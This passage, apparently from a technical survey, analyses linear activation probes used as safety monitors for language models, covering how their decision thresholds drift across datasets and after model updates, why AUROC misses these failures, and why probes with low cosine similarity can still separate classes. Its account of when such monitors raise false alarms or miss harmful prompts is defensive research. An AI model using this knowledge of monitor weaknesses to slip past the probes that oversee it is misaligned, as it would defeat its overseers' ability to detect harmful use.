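At a correlation of 0.95, even the best threshold would barely improve on the results of the authority and loyalty probes. A correlation that high seems unlikely for texts matched only on general features, so a misplaced threshold probably explains at least part of the failure. But the pair accuracy doesn't rule out that the classes also overlap more in the narratives.

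Reblitz-Richardson attributes the misplaced thresholds to a change in the scale of the projections. A separate noise experiment makes this plausible. The same amount of noise did more damage to probes on narratives than on short statements, but the difference mostly disappeared when the noise was proportional to the size of the activations, so the narratives seem to have smaller activations. Shrinking the projections could misplace the six probes' thresholds by different amounts, because the error depends on how far each probe's midpoint is from zero. But a mean offset between short statements and narratives could produce the same failures, and the study did not test the two explanations separately.

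Probes on medical questions show a similar effect of style. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports that, for Llama-3-8B, the probability threshold with the highest J was 0.64 for textbook language, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial language. The best threshold varied by similar amounts in the study's other models. Ranking, measured by AUROC, was steadier. In Gemma-2-2B, AUROC was 0.733 for textbook language and between 0.669 and 0.753 for the other three styles.

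Since J does not depend on class balance, a different share of positives can't explain these swings. Their exact size is uncertain because chance differences between samples can move the best threshold a long way. At an AUROC of 0.70, moving the threshold half a standard deviation from the midpoint lowers J only from 0.29 to 0.26.

### Class balance and the best F1 threshold

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar range of thresholds for probes that detect malicious prompts, though class balance explains part of that range. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained a logistic regression probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability threshold with the highest F1 was 0.01 on the BIPIA and deepset datasets and 0.73 on jayavibhav.

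F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives/(flagged inputs + positives).

Flagging one more input, which is malicious with probability p, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than F1/2. With accurate probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the highest achievable F1.

In BIPIA, 95% of the prompts are malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98, and the threshold that maximizes F1 on accurate probabilities is about 0.49. But Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training. Even if each class's scores were distributed as in training, the probe's log-odds would be too low for BIPIA by ln(95.3/4.7), or about 3.0, and the best threshold on the probe's own probabilities would be about 0.05. Class balance alone would therefore account for two thirds of the shift from 0.5 to 0.01 on the log-odds scale. The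 probe also ranked BIPIA's prompts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.655.

Class balance does not explain the result for deepset. With 37% malicious prompts, the same calculation puts the best threshold between 0.42 and 0.58 if the highest achievable F1 is between 0.6 and 0.9. The actual best threshold was 0.01, and using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 8 points. Many malicious prompts in deepset must therefore have scored well below those in the training data. However, deepset has only 546 prompts. For jayavibhav, using 0.5 instead of the best threshold of 0.73 lowered F1 by less than one point, so the higher threshold makes little practical difference. The three thresholds also belong to different probes, since Fomin trained a new probe for each dataset left out of training.

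The five datasets of only harmless prompts provide clearer evidence, because a false-positive rate does not depend on class balance. At the same threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly, 2.0% on OpenOrca, 4.9% on SoftAge, 7.6% on 10k Prompts and 17.4% on Enron emails. If scores had the same standard deviation on all five datasets, the means for Dolly and Enron would be 1.7 standard deviations apart. Scores on the emails may vary more, in which case a smaller shift in the mean would explain the difference.

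A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms, but many more attacks would go undetected. When Fomin lowered the overall false-positive rate on harmless prompts from 3.0% to 0.4%, the detection rate for attacks on tool-using agents fell from 87.9% to 24.3%.

### When the ranking fails as well

Testing a probe at a fixed threshold can be reasonable even when a better one exists. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which also leaves out one dataset at a time, argues that tuning the threshold on each omitted dataset would test the probe and a calibration method together. It therefore reports results at 0.5, which show how the probe performs without labelled data from the new setting.

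The study also shows how AUROC can reveal that scores are not comparable between datasets. For a small neural network used as a probe, AUROC computed separately on each omitted dataset averaged 0.844. Pooling the predictions from all omitted datasets lowered AUROC to 0.747. The earlier example, in which false and true statements averaged 5 and 7 for cities but 1 and 3 for animals, shows why. If every statement scored exactly its group's average, AUROC would be 1 within each topic but 0.75 in the pooled data, because true statements about animals would score below false ones about cities.

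In some transfers, the ranking within a single target dataset gets worse too. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) transferred probes for checking mathematical reasoning between two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. In all six transfers, the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than a local probe's. In five of the six, a language model's own probability of answering "yes" ranked the cases better than the transferred probe did. The numerical precision and maximum reply length changed along with the dataset, so the experiment can't show which change caused the loss.

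The ranking in the study of regulatory violations also had limits. Its 20 domains all came from one benchmark with a common format. When Sadhu and colleagues pooled 11 datasets on compliance and safety and left out one at a time, the average AUROC on the omitted dataset was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for directions fitted to that dataset. Leaving out all the compliance data or all the safety data lowered AUROC to 0.55 in one case and 0.48 in the other. If the two classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed with the same variance, no threshold can give an accuracy above 0.54 at an AUROC of 0.55.

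## Decision thresholds after a model update

Developers often replace a language model with a further-trained version. Anyone who monitors the old model with a probe must then either train a new probe or reuse the old one. Training a new probe requires labelled prompts, the new model's activations for those prompts and another fit. Reusing the old probe avoids this work but keeps the whole classifier frozen, including its standardisation constants and threshold. Even if the prompts stay the same, the activations that the classifier receives change.

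The threshold matters because crossing it triggers an action. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They choose a single threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with the largest weight on false alarms for harmless prompts. If a model update shifted the scores while the threshold stayed fixed, it would change the balance between these errors without anyone deciding to.

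Even an update that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged can move the scores. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical output scores for every input. Under mild conditions, they prove that the models' final-layer activations are related by

x′ = A x + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. The new model's output layer can compensate for A and c, but a frozen probe cannot. If A left the activations as they were, every projection would still shift by w·c.

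### Rotated directions with similar AUROC

In Tsatsos's study of probes for unsafe requests, each of the four base models had two successors. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each probe on a group it had not been trained on. The table shows the angle between the difference of class means in the base model and the same difference in its successor.

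| Base model | Successor | Angle | AUROC on base model | AUROC after transfer | AUROC of local probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
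| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the angle did not predict the change. These small changes partly hide a loss, because the successors' classes are easier to separate than the base models'. The transferred probe scored below the local one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

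Sampling noise explains little of the rotation. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the noise. If someone splits n examples per class into two halves and computes the difference of class means in each, the two differences have an expected cosine of about

1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d,

where d is the number of coordinates and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 examples per class, this cosine was 0.978 to 0.994. Tsatsos found cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 between the base and distilled models, and correcting for noise changed them by no more than 0.03.

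Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts.

### How much separation a rotation should cost

The angle predicts the class separation. If each class varies equally in all directions, a rotation by θ multiplies the gap between the classes along the old direction by cos θ and leaves the spread unchanged, so the old probe's separation is cos θ times the local probe's.

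A loss of this size has little effect on AUROC. The local probe for the distilled Llama model has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying this d′ by cos 35.1° gives 1.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.886. The transferred probe's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.897.

On the four distilled models, the probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of their separation, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four averages and only the first model's excess is clearly larger than its margin of error. For the instruction-tuned models, the share was above the prediction for two and below it for the other two.

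Activations can move at right angles to a probe's weight vector without changing its scores, which may explain part of the excess. Lee and Kondor define the probe-invisible subspace as the set of directions that don't change the score of any probe in a given collection. For a single probe, this subspace covers all dimensions but one, so an update can turn the line between the class means in many ways without changing any scores.

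Such movement alone can't produce the excess. Suppose the difference between class means rotates by 30°, from (4, 0) to (4, 2.31). Along the old probe's direction, (1, 0), the gap is still 4, so with a spread of 2 in both directions its d′ is still 2. A local probe can also use the new component and reaches 2.31, so the old probe keeps 0.87 of the local probe's d′, which is cos 30°. If the spread along the second axis is 6 instead, the local probe reaches only 2.04 and the old probe keeps 0.98. An old probe keeps more than cos θ only if the difference turns towards directions that a local probe can't use well, for example because they are noisy.

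### False alarms after distillation

Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, using 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models. At the default score threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts on the base models but 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

The highest rate, 68%, means that the median score of the harmless prompts rose above the threshold. A wider spread alone can't explain this, because more than half of these prompts scored below zero on every base model, and stretching the scores around their median would have kept more than half there. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 42% to 68% takes an upward shift of about 0.67 standard deviations. If only the harmless prompts had shifted that far, an AUROC of 0.70 would have fallen to about 0.52, so the toxic prompts'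 scores must have risen too, as they would after a mean offset.

A second threshold, set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts on the same base models. Part of this loss comes from how the scores rank OR-Bench prompts, since AUROC there was only 0.669 to 0.840. If the scores were normally distributed, a new threshold that caught 90% of the toxic prompts would also flag about 45% to 75% of the harmless ones.

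Overfitting is another likely cause. The default threshold caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so the 90% threshold must be higher than zero. However, AUROC was about 0.9 on held-out prompts, so a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe ones there should lie slightly below the midpoint between the classes. Tsatsos probably set the threshold on the same 450 prompts that trained the probe. A classifier with thousands of weights can give its training examples much more extreme scores than new ones. The 19% to 34% figure therefore overstates how much a change of dataset alone would affect a carefully chosen threshold.

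### Updates that damage the ranking

A model update can lower a probe's AUROC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal-related prompts on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

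| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of tests with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the refusal-related probes. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. The models still contained the information, but the old directions no longer captured it well.

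The amount of training is a poor guide to how much a probe's performance drops. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals lowered AUROC on XSTest by 8.1 points. Tsatsos's probes lost at most 1.1 points on the same prompts after distillation on 800,000 examples. The models, layers and training data all differ, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

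AUROC does not detect a uniform shift in the scores, so quantisation could still lower accuracy at a fixed threshold even though it looks harmless in these results. Varshney notes that some quantisation methods add a constant offset to each coordinate, and uses artificial scores to show the possible effect. Shifting all the scores left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. By the accuracy formula, this drop corresponds to a threshold error of about 1.9 spreads. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise. Because the scores were artificial, the experiment does not show how often quantisation causes either problem.

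### False-positive rates after 16 public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how strict thresholds perform after a model update. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model without changing the probes or thresholds. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for 18 tests in all. To reduce the influence of any one sample, they split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

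A threshold counted as failing if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. Eleven of the 18 thresholds failed, ten through extra false alarms and one through missed detections. The table shows seven of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | True-positive rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its Instruct version | 17.4 | 0.396, 0.791 | 0.917, 0.911 |
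| Gemma-2-9B to its instruction-tuned version | 6.8 | 0.413, 0.681 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B to its first fine-tuned stage | 5.9 | 0.710, 0.898 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 0.420, 0.570 | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its Instruct version | 1.6 | 0.371, 0.427 | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 0.828, 0.814 | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738, 0.365 | 0.978, 0.973 |

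In the first test, the false-positive rate rose about 15-fold, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. The signal detection estimators put the threshold 1.3 spreads above the midpoint before the update and 0.1 above it afterwards. On a set with equally many harmful and benign prompts, accuracy would have risen from 0.69 to 0.82. The threshold had been set far from the midpoint to keep false positives rare, and after the update it no longer did so.

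Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The probe raised far fewer false alarms but caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, a downward shift of a little under one standard deviation in both classes would produce both changes.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the 18 tests, so it gave almost no warning. Under Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim applied these criteria, and none of the 18 probes qualified as stale. They then extended the test to other layers for the first group of updates, for 156 combinations. The false-positive rate doubled or halved in about 103 of them, and the AUROC criteria flagged only 2.

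Representation similarity was also a poor guide to whether the probe's threshold still worked. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the false-positive rate tripled even though centred kernel alignment, which mean offsets don't affect, was at least 0.993 in every layer tested.

These counts are not an estimate of how often updates in general cause failures. Eight of the nine tests in the first group failed, compared with three of nine in the second. The first group started from base models and used prompts without a chat template, which is the formatting a chat model expects. The second group consisted mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions, and it used their templates, so Shire and Kim can't separate the effect of the update from that of the format. In three of the second group's tests, the update also changed the formatted prompt. When Shire and Kim used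 the last token's activation instead of an average over the user's message, none of the second group's thresholds failed through extra false alarms, but more failed through missed detections.

When Shire and Kim loosened the thresholds to target a 5% false-positive rate, 6 of the 18 failed instead of 11.

### Offset and spread of the scores

To find out what had moved, Shire and Kim took the benign prompts' scores from the old model and adjusted them to have the same mean and standard deviation as the scores from the new one:

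adjusted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀.

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. They compared the change in the false-positive rate for the adjusted scores with the actual change. In the first group of updates, the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 of the 156 combinations. The adjustment came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 103 of these, while adjusting the mean alone did so in 32. In the second group, the numbers were 17 and 9 out of 22. An offset alone therefore can't account for many of the failures, because the spread of the scores also changed and a strict threshold is sensitive to spread. The adjustment uses the new scores, so it explains the change after the update but does not predict it.

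The same two quantities can be measured on stored benign prompts without new labels. Shire and Kim used them to estimate the new false-positive rate, assuming a bell curve, and raised an alarm if the estimate had doubled or halved. This check flagged 92% of the damaged combinations and cleared 90% of the others.

Their fine-tuning runs show that a shift almost at right angles to the probe can still matter. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples. After 25 training steps, both runs had moved the average benign activation a long way compared with the standard deviation of a single coordinate.

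| Training data | Length of shift | Cosine with probe direction | Shift along probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.09 |

The last column is the product of the previous two. The PKU-SafeRLHF shift was less than twice as long as the shift from general training, but its component along the probe was over 50 times as large. The false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of about 10 after safety training and 1.6 after general training, averaged across layers on a logarithmic scale. The error was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run on the same data might give different results.

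### What resetting and realignment restored

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. It did not always restore detection, which also depends on how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. After the update of Mistral-7B v0.1, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, down from 39.6% before the update. In most other tests, detection was about as good as before or better.

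Realignment instead fits a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using the same prompts in both, and then applies the frozen probe and threshold to the mapped activations. The prompts need no labels. In Duan's experiments, realignment repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

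Shire and Kim tested realignment on both groups of public updates and on their nine fine-tuning runs, and found that it preserved AUROC but often left the threshold wrong. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and in 13 of 27 when the map was restricted to rotations and reflections. At a strict threshold, even a small error in the map can change the false-positive rate substantially. For example, if the map narrows the benign scores by 10% around their mean, a 1% false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%.

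The results of recomputing the standardisation constants on the new model depended on the prompts used. With the balanced set of harmful and benign prompts from the probe's training, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 99% benign, it was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and over 20 times on the other. Recentring works only if both classes are about equally common. In mostly benign traffic, the average is close to the benign mean, so subtracting it moves the benign prompts up to where the midpoint between the classes used to be. With a d′ of 2, this is a shift of one standard deviation, which raises a 1% false-positive rate to 9%.

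## Why probes with low cosine similarity can still separate the classes

The probes that Tsatsos moved to updated models lost little AUROC, even though the difference between the class means had rotated by up to 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82). Two probes can both work at far lower cosines, because probes with different directions can still rank the same inputs in nearly the same order.

### Class separation along any direction

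Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the class means in the target data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within the classes. It contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. A probe with weights w projects the class means to w·μ₊ and w·μ₋, so the gap between them is w·δ. The variance of the projections within a class is wᵀΣw, which is the sum of w_i w_j times the covariance of coordinates i and j, over all pairs. The class separation along w is therefore

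d′(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

How well a probe with direction w separates two classes depends on the ratio of the distance between the class means along w to the spread of each class along w. Multiplying w by a positive number changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A second probe separates the classes as well as the first if its ratio is the same, whatever the angle between the two probes.

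If the noise has the same spread σ in all directions, a probe at an angle θ to δ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, as an old probe does when a model update rotates the mean difference:

d′ = D cos θ, where D = ‖δ‖/σ.

D is the full separation, which a probe pointing along δ would achieve. The table shows the AUROC for several cosines and values of D.

| Cosine with δ | D = 3 | D = 6 | D = 20 |
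|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.856 | 0.983 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.664 | 0.802 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.664 | 0.921 |

A probe with a cosine of 0.2 keeps a fifth of the local probe's separation, D. That leaves 4 when D is 20, so the classes hardly overlap, but only 0.6 when D is 3, which makes the probe not much better than chance. The local probe's AUROC may not show which case applies, because it already rounds to 1.000 at D = 5, where a probe with a cosine of 0.2 has an AUROC of only 0.76.

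It is unclear how often D is as large as 20 in language models. Ying and colleagues report values from 22 to 2,725 for their datasets, using a definition of D that also covers unequal noise. These figures are probably much too high, because they estimated each one from about 2,000 examples at most. That is fewer than the number of coordinates in the activations, so the best direction could fit chance patterns in those examples. Their local probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on every dataset, but a d′ of 2.3 is enough for that.

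### Coordinates that barely vary

When the noise is unequal across directions, two probes can have low cosine similarity and almost the same scores. Suppose the class means differ by 3 along the first coordinate and not at all along the second. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have a cosine similarity of 1/√26, or about 0.20.

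Both probes have a gap of 3. The first has a spread of 1, and the second has a spread of

√(1² + (5 × 0.01)²) ≈ 1.001.

The two probes have separations of 3 and 2.996, and both have an AUROC of 0.98. The second probe has weights (1, 5). The weight of 5 dominates its direction but adds almost no variation to its scores, because the coordinate it multiplies hardly changes from one input to the next. A third probe with weights (1, −5) works equally well, although its cosine with the second is −0.92.

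The cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. If we record the second coordinate in units a hundredth as large, its values become 100 times larger and its weight drops from 5 to 0.05. The probe computes the same scores as before, but its cosine with (1, 0) becomes 0.999. Tsatsos converts both probes' weights to raw activation units before comparing them, which makes the cosine well defined. However, weights on coordinates that barely vary still count fully toward the cosine.

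Language models leave a lot of room for probe weights to differ. The activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, but their variance is concentrated in far fewer dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective number below 100 in one place and below 200 in another. The training data hardly constrain a probe's weights along the thousands of remaining directions. A penalty on large weights shrinks the weights along these directions, but a weak penalty leaves much of their noise.

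Probes for the same property can therefore have different directions even when their training data come from one source. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained ten toxicity probes on separate 500-example subsets of one dataset and report low cosine similarity between the probes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of small recurrent networks that solve puzzles, found that several maze probes reached 78% to 85% accuracy while their directions varied widely between random seeds.

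### Weights that cancel noise

A probe's direction may also differ from the difference of class means because another direction separates the classes better. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, a 2018 article on brain imaging, gives the example of a small region of a brain scan that carries no information about the stimulus but shares noise with a region that does. A linear classifier can subtract the shared noise by giving the uninformative region a large negative weight.

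The same thing can happen in two dimensions. Suppose the class means again differ by 3 along the first coordinate only. The first coordinate contains noise n with standard deviation 1, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.5. The second coordinate contains only n/5. The probe (1, 0) has a spread of √1.25 ≈ 1.12, a d′ of 2.7 and an AUROC of 0.97. The probe (1, −5) cancels n, which leaves a spread of 0.5, a d′ of 6 and an AUROC above 0.999. The cosine similarity between the two probes is 0.20.

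Trained probes often point far from the difference of class means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes that distinguish between hidden states labelled as failed and those labelled as recovering, across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. It compares each probe's weight vector with its activation pattern, which describes how the activations change as the probe's score changes. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weight vector's median cosine with the pattern was 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-7B.

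If the noise were equal in all directions, probes at these angles would keep less than a third of the available separation. Logistic regression would then be unlikely to produce them, so the noise is probably unequal or correlated across coordinates. Some of the angle also comes from variation between fits. Each probe was trained five times on different parts of the data, and the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference.

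*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares probe weights with vectors computed from contrasts between groups, on a task with three types of medical error. The two kinds of direction had low cosines, from 0.23 to 0.54, but nearly equal accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%. This doesn't show that the two methods agreed on individual inputs. Since both were wrong about half the time, they may have made quite different errors.

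### Five orthogonal truth directions

Two orthogonal probes can both classify well if the information is redundant. Suppose 25 coordinates each separate the classes with a d′ of 3, and their noise is independent and equal. The 25 probes that each read a single coordinate are all orthogonal, and each has an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that averages all 25 coordinates has a d′ of 3 × √25 = 15, and its cosine similarity with each single-coordinate probe is 1/√25 = 0.2.

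Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found orthogonal truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B. Their data covered ten domains: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth, lies that agree with a user's mistaken belief, statements made under an instruction to be dishonest, and three scenarios in which a model has a reason to deceive. They trained one probe to tell truth from falsehood in all ten domains together, and then removed its direction w from every activation:

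x_new = x − (w·x)w, with w scaled to length one.

Ying and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe and removed its direction, w, from the activations, so that every activation had a projection of zero onto w. They then trained a second probe on the new activations, removed its direction too, and continued until they had five directions, each at right angles to the others. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and they report that the other four also performed well across the domains.

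When noise is unequal across directions, a second probe can still separate the classes after the first probe's direction is removed. The first probe points along Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the noise covariance, so removing its direction can leave part of δ in place. With equal noise and unlimited data, the first probe would point along δ itself, and removing that direction would make the class means coincide. Suppose δ = (3, 30) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, so that each coordinate alone has a d′ of 3. The best probe has weights (1, 0.1) and a d′ of 4.24. Removing its direction leaves only the direction (−0.1, 1), along which the means differ by 29.7 and the standard deviation is 10.0. The second probe is orthogonal to the first but still has a d′ of 2.97 and an AUROC of 0.98.

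*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states that removing a probe's weight direction usually leaves information that another linear probe can recover, whereas removing the direction of the mean difference leaves no such information. In the example, removing δ leaves the direction (1, −0.1), along which the gap between the class means is 3 − 3 = 0.

A single domain has only one mean difference δ, and five orthogonal probes may all detect parts of it, so they don't necessarily correspond to five separate representations of truth.

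Ying and colleagues also used the method to find directions that do not transfer. After removing the directions shared by all or several domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in the others. By construction, their directions are orthogonal to the five general directions, which are also orthogonal to one another. Two probes with a cosine of zero can therefore both succeed on the same data, or one can fail to transfer.

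### A guarantee from the margin

At high cosines, it is possible to guarantee that two probes make identical decisions. Subtract the data's mean from every activation, and let R be the length of the longest activation that results. Let w and w′ be two directions of length one at an angle θ, both used with the same threshold. By the same bound as for borrowed thresholds, their projections of an activation x differ by at most

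‖w − w′‖ ‖x‖ ≤ 2R sin(θ/2).

The margin γ is the smallest distance from any activation to the first probe's decision boundary. If 2R sin(θ/2) is less than γ, switching from w to w′ can't move any activation across the threshold, so the probes agree on every input. With R = 10 and γ = 1, for example, this condition holds when the angle θ is less than 5.7 degrees, or the cosine is above 0.995.

This guarantee can't explain why two probes with a cosine similarity of 0.2, which are about 78 degrees apart, both work. All projections lie between −R and R, so if there are activations on both sides of the threshold, the margin is at most R. The condition then requires 2 sin(θ/2) to be below 1, so it fails at any angle of 60 degrees or more.

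A margin usually guarantees that a second probe will separate the classes only if its angle to the first is very small. This is because the length of an activation depends on all its coordinates, while the margin depends on a single direction. If each of 4,096 coordinates has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a typical activation has a length of about 64. If the class means are 6 units apart, each lies only 3 units from the boundary midway between them. Even if no activation came closer than that, the guarantee would require a cosine above 0.9989. With Gaussian noise, some activations come much closer and a few cross the boundary, so there may be no margin. Yet in the same data, a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the first probe has an AUROC of 0.98.

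The condition is strict because it covers the worst case, in which the longest activation points along w − w′. It also requires the two probes to agree on every input, though a probe can be useful without this.

Version space is the set of all weight vectors that classify the training data correctly. *Playing Billiard in Version Space* describes how each training example rules out part of the space of possible weights, with only the most restrictive examples forming the boundary of what remains. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin, chooses the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside version space. But Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2000), in *Robust Bayes Point Machines*, point out that version space may be elongated or irregular, and they got better results with an estimate of its centre of mass. An elongated version space can contain correct classifiers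 far outside the sphere. Coordinates that barely vary produce this shape, because large changes to their weights don't change the classifications.

### Low cosines and failed transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that probes fail on new tasks because probes for different tasks have different directions. They trained probes on seven question sets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's data, but AUROC dropped a lot in most other transfers. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5. Cosine similarity correlated at 0.59 with how close the transferred probe's AUROC came to that of the probe trained on the target set.

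The failures are real, since AUROC was measured directly, but the evidence for their cause is weaker. A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to an R² of 0.35, so the cosine leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. A cosine just below 0.5 is also far above the chance level in 3,584 dimensions, so the directions are not close to orthogonal.

Another result from Azizian and colleagues suggests that a probe can classify well despite a low cosine. They added up the weights of all seven task-specific probes and used the sum as a single probe, which performed only slightly worse than the originals. They regard this as support for the view that the seven weight vectors are orthogonal. If the vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the sum works on all seven tasks even though its cosine with each of them is only 1/√7, or about 0.38.

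Other studies infer from low cosines that a model represents two properties independently. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three tasks in five models. Most cosines between the directions were below 0.17 in absolute value, and the study concludes that they occupy nearly independent subspaces. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about six properties of a model's self-monitoring, because no two probes had a cosine above 0.25 in absolute value.

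Applying each probe to the other properties' data would test more directly than cosine similarity whether its scores are specific to one property. By the separation formula, whether a probe for property A responds to property B depends on w_A·δ_B, the projection of B's mean difference onto A's probe. The cosine between w_A and w_B doesn't measure this. In the metacognition study, the probe weights were nearly orthogonal, but the mean differences had much in common. A single principal component explained 68% to 97% of the variance among them, which the study attributes to a common signal that the prompt has been modified.

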